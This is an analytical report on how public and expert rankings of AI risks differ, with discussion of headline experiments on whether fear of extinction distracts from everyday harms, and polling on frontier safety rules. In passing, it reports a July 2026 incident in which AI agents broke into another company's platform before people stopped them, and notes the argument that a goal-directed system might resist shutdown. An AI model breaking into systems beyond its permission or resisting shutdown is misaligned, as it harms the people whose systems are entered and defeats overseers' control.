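The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar split in its own field. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA staff compared the risks of 31 environmental problems and set the results beside opinion polls. The public worried a great deal about hazardous waste, which the staff considered a smaller risk than many other problems. Montague, in *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16*, lists indoor air pollution and global warming among the subjects of low public concern, but the staff ranked both much higher. People who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test later used the report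 to argue for that test, so a comparison of rankings can serve a political campaign.

The EPA Science Advisory Board later had a committee of 39 scientists and other experts review the comparison. *Comparing perceptions of risk* sets the board's priorities beside a US poll from March 1990, in which 66% called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem. Only 17% said so of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. Radon is natural and invisible, and no company put it in people's homes. By then, however, 48% called climate change very serious. The polls aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the public can become alarmed about an obscure danger within a few years, without it first causing a disaster on the scale experts fear.

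### Four explanations, tested on AI

#### Knowledge

General knowledge about AI doesn't seem to move people toward safety researchers' priorities, which suggests that the two lists don't differ simply because the public knows too little. The AI experts Pew surveyed know far more than the public and worry less about most things. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, and another in which computer science students saw less risk than the general public. The Swiss assembly members reported a more favorable view of AI after their four days of learning and debate, though there was no comparison group.

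Familiarity with particular arguments is a more promising explanation. Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who knew the concepts of AI safety were more worried, although they may have been worried before they learned them. An engineer can know how to train a model without ever having considered why it might resist being switched off. Not knowing such arguments may explain some of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, including other AI experts.

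#### Values

People can agree on the facts and still rank harms differently. Suppose two people both think there is a one in a thousand chance that AI kills everyone this century. One multiplies that by eight billion lives, gets eight million expected deaths, and ranks extinction above almost any everyday harm. The other gives little weight to such small probabilities and worries more about her daughter's schooling. More information about AI wouldn't necessarily bring their rankings closer together.

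The open answers also show that people value things expert surveys measure poorly. The most common reason Pew's respondents gave for seeing high risk was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, and one woman said that hardship is "essential to forming our character." The Delphi panel rated ten kinds of harm, but it is hard to say what would count as a catastrophic loss of character. Jensen and colleagues' interviews suggest that the two groups have similar basic moral concerns, so any disagreement is more likely to be about how to weigh them. Researchers could test this by asking safety researchers and members of the public to rank the same outcomes, described with the same probabilities.

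#### Exposure to the harm

Differences in exposure might explain why people disagree about the everyday harms of AI. In Anthropic's interviews, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline because of AI. In the Public Record survey, educators were among the occupational groups most worried about dependence on AI. But exposure can't explain why safety researchers fear extinction more than the public does, because everyone is exposed to that risk.

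For jobs, the pattern is less clear. Only 4% of the Claude users described economic displacement from experience, while another 14% expected it, so fear of losing work is mostly a prediction. By contrast, 29% described unreliable output from experience and 8% expected it. In the Anthropic survey, fear of losing work was nearly 10 points more common among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with at most a high school education, which makes sense if AI is better at office work than at manual work. Yet only 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it.

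Using AI may reassure people by showing them its limits, or worried people may avoid it. Either way, being familiar with the technology is different from being exposed to its harms. AI experts are very familiar with it, and many have careers that benefit from its growth. That could help explain why they worry less about jobs than the public does, but testing this would require a survey that compares experts in secure and insecure jobs.

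#### Distrust

Distrust of AI companies is widespread. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted them to make decisions about AI, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. In French-speaking Switzerland, 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities.

People also bring it up themselves. One Civiqs respondent wrote, "AI doesn't scare me. Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do." To someone who thinks like that, job loss, weak regulation and loss of control all result from letting the wrong people decide. A safety researcher is more likely to treat them as separate problems, because even an honest company could build a system it can't control.

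But experts share some of this distrust. The Delphi panel put concentrated power near the top of its concerns, and Pew's experts were about as likely as the public to fear that government regulation wouldn't go far enough. People who trust their government can also fear uncontrollable AI. The Swiss respondents had fairly high trust in their authorities and still worried a great deal. Of the four explanations, distrust is the best supported by what people say, but it does more to explain how they understand the danger than why their ranking differs from the experts'.

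### Where the public may be right, and where it may not

The public's views on nuclear power and waste were more defensible than critics usually allow. The specialists of 1979 counted average deaths, which left out the possibility of a disaster and who had agreed to the risk. The EPA's staff judged the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low partly because the agency was already spending heavily on it. They also assessed risks to the whole population, while a family living beside a toxic dump has good reason to care more about its own well water. Similarly, even if an economist is right that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, a 58-year-old translator may still be right to worry.

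The specialists of 1979 could consult death statistics for most of the items on their list, but safety researchers have none for AI systems escaping control. Specialists and superforecasters also disagree widely about the chance of extinction, so a member of the public who treats their estimates with caution isn't ignoring settled science.

The public may have been more perceptive about loss of control than AI experts in general. In Germany, the public thought it more likely than the experts did. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fits the public's expectation somewhat better, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people were eventually able to stop the agents.

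Radon and global warming support the case for safety researchers' priorities. The public paid little attention to either while specialists were already concerned, because neither had produced a memorable disaster. Homeowners who learn about radon late can still install a fan, although some will already have been harmed. But if an AI system escapes control permanently, nobody can use the experience to do better next time. Misplaced fear can also do harm. Where opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running, the air pollution probably killed far more people than the reactors would have.

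Some people who fear AI also seem to have the wrong danger in mind. Civiqs reports fears that AI will become sentient and act in its own interests. An expert who says AI isn't conscious could reassure someone who thinks it must be conscious to be dangerous. But the argument that a system might resist being switched off depends on the system having a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

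## Testing whether one worry crowds out another

In three experiments with 10,800 people, reading about catastrophic danger from AI did not reliably make people take everyday harm less seriously. This is fairly good evidence that the distraction hypothesis is wrong about readers, but there is much less evidence about legislators, funders and researchers. Research on climate change suggests that this distinction matters, because during the COVID-19 pandemic people paid much less attention to climate change but seem to have worried about it almost as much as before.

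### The dispute in 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed it, and critics objected within weeks. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes Nature's editorial, which compared such warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand."

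At a meeting that summer, AI executives gave President Biden voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks." In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and complained that the phrase alluded to an apocalypse rather than to harms already happening. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a similar point. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, companies that talk about existential risk look safety-minded and so face less pressure over the harm they already cause.

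Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explained in more detail how distraction might work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and academics can study only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a prominent worry tends to become more prominent. Richards and colleagues objected to making existential risk a global priority, though not to research on it. They thought the priority would take effort away from workers, privacy and biased decisions, and from problems outside AI such as climate change. One of the four is a vice president at Google, so not everyone in the industry supported the talk of extinction.

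The argument continued in academic journals, where *AI and the falling sky* added that talk of existential risk diverts attention from sharing AI's benefits fairly. On the other side, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent extinction, so people could work on both.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments online between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a prediction to fit the data.

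The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines about existential risk, five about everyday harm, five about AI's benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short opening text. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated possible effects of AI. Study 1 asked how likely AI is to cause a given harm "or be capable of causing" it. The researchers realized this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so Study 2 asked separately how likely the harm was over the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

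The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Study 1 (scale 1–5) | Study 2 (scale 1–10) | Study 3 (scale 1–5) | Study 3 (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | +0.28 (0.00) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) | +0.31 (0.25) |
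| Capability, everyday harm | +0.18 (0.00) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, everyday harm | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | not asked | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, everyday harm | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | not asked | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from everyday harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. In Study 1, the rating of AI's capability to cause everyday harm rose by 0.18 points instead, perhaps because frightening news about AI makes people warier of AI in general. The increases in the everyday harm ratings in Study 3 were small enough to be due to chance.

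Participants in Study 3 thought everyday harm was more likely than existential harm, but rated the two about equal in impact. That is strange, since a catastrophe for humanity ought to have more impact than biased hiring software. Some participants may have rated the impact on lives like their own. The impact question seems to be an imprecise measure, and the one result that favors the critics also came from it.

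### The drop in Study 2

In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of everyday harm 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. On its own, a drop of that size would rarely occur by chance. But Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses, and testing 27 effects that don't exist would, on average, produce one or two that look real. Correcting for the number of tests raises the p-value to 0.051, just above the usual cutoff. A result this close to the cutoff doesn't rule out an effect.

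Study 3 repeated the comparison and found a rise of 0.11 points. It was more precise because it had more participants and each rated every statement about everyday harm, while those in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. Based on a calculation from the published p-values, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of Study 3's three ten-point ratings of everyday harm.

However, Study 3 recruited only Americans. If the drop in Study 2 came mostly from the British participants, Study 3 could not have reproduced it. Comparing the two countries within Study 2 would help settle this.

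Even a real drop might not mean that people were distracted. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well call a deepfake less significant by comparison, without caring any less about deepfakes. The rated likelihood of everyday harm rose in the same study, though that rise could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but their article's title, which says that such narratives "do not distract," is a little too strong. Hoes puts it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

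### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show whether the effects last or build up over a year of following the news. By 2024, participants had also lived through many months of warnings about extinction. If that coverage had already made people care less about everyday harm, it would have affected the group that read no headlines too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

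Like polls that ask people to rate every item on a list, the experiments might miss a change in which danger people put first. The first two studies asked for rankings as well as ratings, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings, which measure how likely and severe people think each danger is, rather than how worried they are about it.

Institutions face harder trade-offs than readers do. An editor with room for only one AI story has to drop the other, and a foundation that funds work on one risk has less money for the rest. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open its effect on public agendas, funding and regulation.

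Events since 2024 may also matter. Headlines about loss of control were forecasts then, but since July 2026 they could report that AI agents broke into another company's platform. Real incidents might be more likely than forecasts to draw people's concern away from everyday harms, or they might make both seem like parts of one problem. Repeating Study 3 with headlines from this year would help show which.

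Carry-over would require worry about everyday harm to affect worry about existential risk, the reverse of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's design can test part of this, since one group read only about everyday harm. Their article plots that group's ratings of existential risk, but its text doesn't estimate how they differ from the ratings of people who read nothing. The finding about distraction doesn't settle the question, because an effect may run in only one direction. The data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison.

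A statistical analysis in the article separated participants' answers about existential and everyday harm into two distinct groups. This is weak evidence against carry-over, since it suggests that people don't have a single fear of AI that rises and falls as a whole. The two worries could still be linked, and voters' estimates of different AI risks were related in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey.

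### An hour of argument at Harvard

Some people have heard the case for existential risk at much greater length. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and afterward.

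The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Estimates changed most among the newcomers, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to raise theirs.

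This weakly supports the idea that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains part of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the study.

The event also can't show whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries, because the survey didn't cover any others. The share of people who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 73% to 85%. But people can agree that extinction should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without choosing what should get less attention, and Richards and colleagues' objection is about that choice. Researchers could ask people to divide 100 points among extinction, jobs, privacy and children's safety, before and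 after a talk. Finding out whether people would then act on their worries would require message tests of the kind Trippenbach and colleagues discuss.

### Climate change and the finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for longer. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers have since tested it using recessions, a pandemic and a war.

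In this research, the near threat is supposed to displace the distant one, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. The climate studies therefore bear most directly on whether worry about everyday harm could displace worry about existential risk, which would count against carry-over.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They found that as attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber herself is a co-author, which makes the result more persuasive.

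Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found much the same in Britain. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, they asked 1,858 people the same questions in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

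Evensen and colleagues, like Hoes and Gilardi, measured beliefs about a danger more than the feeling of worry. They also note that school strikes and the Australian wildfires might have raised concern between the two surveys, hiding a drop caused by the pandemic.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), which analyzes a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the fall of 2023, suggests that one threat may even heighten worry about another. About 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about suffering from extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with about 44% of those it had affected least. War may make people more alert to other ways their society could break down. But the survey took place only once, so it can't rule out that people who worry more in general also describe the war's effects in stronger terms.

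Other results support the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions, and a European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered support for climate policies compared with a message about climate alone. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and notes that pressing daily concerns may reduce climate anxiety, especially among people who already face hardship. Someone about to lose her job to AI might likewise have little energy left to worry about extinction, even if financially secure survey respondents can worry about both.

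The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, whereas losing a job to AI and losing control of AI involve the same technology and often the same companies. A person who learns to distrust those companies over one worry may distrust them over the other. For institutions, however, the shared subject could increase competition for attention, because the same reporters and legislative committees tend to handle both.

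### Competition for institutional attention

The critics of 2023 would have a better argument if they based it on a finite pool of attention rather than a finite pool of worry. People could remain just as worried about biased software while newspapers wrote about it less and legislators held fewer hearings on it.

Swoboda and colleagues report that attention to existential risk hasn't crowded out concern about AI's present harms. Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew after existential risk became prominent, and funders continued to support organizations that work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasized existential risk, but argue that an international meeting naturally deals with global problems, just as a climate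 summit concentrates on warming rather than local air pollution.

These facts rule out a collapse of interest in everyday harm, but growing interest in AI as a whole could hide a smaller loss. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year, 20 of them about bias, and 300 the next year, 40 of them about bias. Coverage of bias has doubled, but its share has fallen from 20% to 13%. An advocate might be pleased with the total, but the share matters more to someone competing for a legislator's limited time. Evensen and colleagues measured the share of tweets, which suits this question better than a count of searches. Even a falling share wouldn't prove that talk of extinction was the cause, because another topic might have taken the space.

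At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about distraction. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he said he had been wrong and had reached that conclusion more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence had not borne out a distraction effect on either individual opinions or the groups that lobby for policy. He also thought campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

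Drawing on risk management, Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, its managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests a much stricter limit for a technology that might kill everyone. His crude guide is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI this century is far above that, although a risk per flight and a risk per century aren't really comparable.

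Richards and colleagues compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even the tiniest probability decisive. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He argues persuasively that institutions shouldn't dismiss the danger, but this doesn't settle how much attention it should get, or whether that attention would be taken away from everyday harms. He accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that people work on both kinds of risk together.

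Some measures address both present and future dangers better than others. Richards and colleagues agree that keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons would help against both. But they warn that limiting the open release of AI models, which could make sense as a precaution against loss of control, might interfere with rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction argument, say that removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for reducing present harm but do little to prevent extinction.

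## Support for measures against catastrophic risk, and how firm it is

Large majorities of Americans support safety rules for powerful AI, even when pollsters mention slower progress or competition with China. Support for halting development is much lower and depends heavily on which other options the poll offers. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing support for safety rules among people worried mainly about jobs or children with support among people worried mainly about loss of control, so there is only indirect evidence on whether worries about jobs or children lead people to support these rules.

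### Six measures and the closest poll on each

Quinnipiac's September poll and two other surveys together come closest to covering the main measures against catastrophic risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company ran for itself in June. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from the summer of 2025.

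| Measure | What it would do | Closest question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluators look for dangerous abilities before the public can use a model | Independent review of the most powerful systems (Verasight) | 89% |
| Independent audit | Outsiders check a system that is already in use | Audits of AI that makes important decisions about people (Program for Public Consultation) | 78% |
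| Incident reporting | Developers tell the authorities when a model does something dangerous | Publication of safety test results (Verasight) | 89% |
| Power to halt a system | Officials block a release, or a developer shuts down a running model | Federal authority to block a risky release (Verasight) | 80% |
| Pause | Developers stop building more powerful systems for a time | Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University) | 30% |
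| Treaty | Countries accept common limits and ways of checking them | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Program for Public Consultation) | 74% |

The figures for audits and a treaty come from questions about other kinds of AI. The audits would cover programs that decide who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, and the treaty would cover weapons that fire without a human decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far more demanding treaty, under which countries would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper acknowledges that this would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. Someone could easily favor a ban on autonomous weapons and still oppose this treaty.

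Incident reporting has no close match. Test results show what a developer found before release, while an incident report covers what went wrong afterward.

The strongest single result showing support for frontier rules comes from a Quinnipiac University poll, in which 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed it. The poll is recent, uses a probability sample and includes a tradeoff in the question, but the question covers all AI developers, including those whose models pose little danger.

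On almost the same days, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But human control is a goal, so people can want it and still oppose every measure in the table.

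### Stopping, slowing down and regulating

In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Labow reports that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Advocates can therefore claim majority support for slowing development, but not for stopping it completely.

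A poll from a campaign group shows how much support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. When the choice was between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban was two-thirds lower, at 21%, and 66% chose the standards.

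The Future of Life Institute published the other poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, although a company can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Among respondents who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach.

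Such answers make sense if people are marking every policy they could accept. Quinnipiac's 30% is the share who would choose a stop over the other options, while Bryson Gillette's figure is closer to the share who would accept one. The larger figure still matters politically, because legislators often vote on a single bill with no milder alternative. But a government that wanted to avoid a pause could probably win over much of the public by offering safety standards.

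### How campaign groups word their questions

Support for testing is lower in the campaigners' results than in independent polling. The AI Policy Institute found 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release, 65% for a formal review process and 59% for national security testing, compared with Verasight's 89%. Part of the difference arises because the institute counted unsure respondents separately, while the four answers Verasight reports add up to 100%. Leaving out the unsure respondents raises the institute's figures to about 85%, 77% and 72%.

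The sponsor's influence is easier to see in questions that ask people to agree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question didn't explain how the switch would work or mention any drawbacks, so it is hard to see why anyone would object. The institute also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That statement combines two claims, so people who accepted only one couldn't answer accurately.

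How pollsters describe the options also affects support. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and standards that would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and 8% chose it. An industry group could have described that option as strict enforcement of existing laws, and more people would probably have chosen it.

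Bryson Gillette's descriptions were more balanced, covering both the enormous benefits that supporters expect from superhuman AI and the extreme risks that critics fear. They also included the claim that many researchers think AI could go from expert to superhuman ability within months or even weeks. Few Americans are likely to think of that possibility unprompted when they answer a poll.

A poll can be right even when its sponsor has an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey sponsored by a coalition of creative organizations that want limits on how AI companies use their work. The AP-NORC poll had no such sponsor, and it also found human control of AI far ahead of competition with China. The least reliable results are the ones no independent pollster has reproduced with a harder question, such as the 86% support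 for an off switch.

### What people would give up for safety

Asking people whether they support a measure "even if it slows down AI development" is a weak test of their commitment, because the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast would see a slowdown as a benefit. A harder test would be whether they would still support the measure if it delayed a cancer drug by five years. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so such a delay might change some minds.

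It would have to be believable, though. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. They heard an optimistic case for AI and a case for safety rules, and many doubted the optimistic case's promises about health, food and the economy. People who don't expect AI to cure cancer won't think that delaying AI would delay a cure.

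Researchers can also measure priorities without asking about them directly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

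People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. They therefore chose roughly 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. Some pairs would have had the same objective in both proposals, which reduces the gap. If half the pairs did, people chose safety over innovation in about 62% of the remaining pairs.

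That preference is clear but far from unanimous. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% of Americans said safety should come before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people in the experiment may have accepted an innovation-first proposal for its other features. But legislators also vote on packages of measures, so the experiment's smaller majority may better predict how voters would react to a real bill.

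The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, Britain and Germany. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. The proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, so the experiment measures support for cautious regulation in general and doesn't test support for rules on frontier AI.

### The argument about China

When pollsters make them choose, most Americans seem to reject a common argument against strict AI rules, which is that they would let China take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered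 voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

The choice is harder than those majorities suggest, because many of the same people also want the United States to lead in AI. In an earlier survey, Swartz found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping the American lead. Claims Journal reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important to stay ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think it is important for the country to be the leader in AI (54% versus 34%).

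An older poll suggests that the argument can change people's minds. America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, asked Americans which AI policies they preferred, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. But everyone heard the same message, so some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster wanted to hear.

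Randomly assigning the messages avoids that problem. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment that did this with messages about an arms race between the two countries. Most of the messages barely changed people's preferences, but one led to 27% less agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment didn't cover rules for frontier AI, and it predates the current competition over advanced models, so researchers should repeat it and measure support for testing requirements and a pause.

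Distrust of China is a bigger problem for a treaty than for domestic rules. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI development. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for coordinating safety standards with allies, the lowest among the measures it compared by party. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation.

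Distrust could also lead people to want a treaty. Engagious found that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% preferred to race ahead. The first option lets people have both safety and American power, which may be why more voters chose it, but it assumes that other countries would accept the restrictions.

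### Arguments from both sides

The University of Maryland survey comes closest to a public debate. The university's Program for Public Consultation gave participants background on AI, then five arguments for testing AI programs before release, alternating with five against. The tests would cover programs that make important decisions in areas such as banking, hiring and healthcare. Participants rated each argument before giving their final view.

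Between 77% and 84% of participants found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. The argument against testing that most participants found convincing was that federal officials could use the tests to impose their own political bias. More than half the sample must have found both this argument and the top argument for testing convincing. Yet 79% ended up in favor of testing, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. The University of Maryland reports that support was 81% in 2024.

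This is good evidence that support can withstand opposition, with two qualifications. The survey didn't measure people's views before presenting the arguments, and it had no random comparison group that skipped them, so it can't show whether the debate changed any minds. Also, only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable," so at least nine points of the 79% came from people who found it tolerable at best.

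Agreement on safety rules also weakens when people are asked who should enforce them. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll, 28% of voters thought the tech industry should regulate AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should generally have the final word when it disagrees with a company about safety, 16% said the company should, and 35% weren't sure. Asked about a particular Anthropic model, 56% didn't know enough to say whether they trusted the company or the government more to judge the model's safety.

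Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation," because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. A bill with 86% support as an idea could lose much of that support once opponents start talking about the agency that would administer it.

### Whether everyday worries carry over to frontier rules

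Support for safety standards is so high that it must extend well beyond people who fear loss of control. In Quinnipiac University's poll, only 14% didn't support independent standards. Even if all of them were among the 52% who worried more about misuse than about autonomous agents, nearly three-quarters of that group would still support the standards.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. At least roughly 60% of the sample must therefore have wanted both, which is about three-quarters of the people who wanted protection for workers.

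These minimums show that the two concerns are compatible, but not that one causes the other. They are also little guide to the views of the much smaller group whose main worry is jobs. If that group made up a fifth of Quinnipiac's sample, the poll's results would be consistent with anywhere from 30% to 100% of the group supporting the standards. And when almost everyone supports a measure, extra worry about jobs can hardly raise support further. Its effect would be easier to detect in the share of people who strongly support a measure, or in support for something less popular, such as a complete stop.

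The closest direct evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government tests, incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. That fits the idea that people can support rules for frontier AI because of everyday harm.

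Participants in the focus groups heard about jobs, data centers, children and privacy, then about catastrophic danger, and then about the policies. Nobody heard only the part about jobs, so the groups can't show which part persuaded people. Participants may also have liked the policies on their own merits or distrusted the companies. Focus groups are too small to show how common a view is, and the summary doesn't name a sponsor, so readers can't judge whether one influenced the results.

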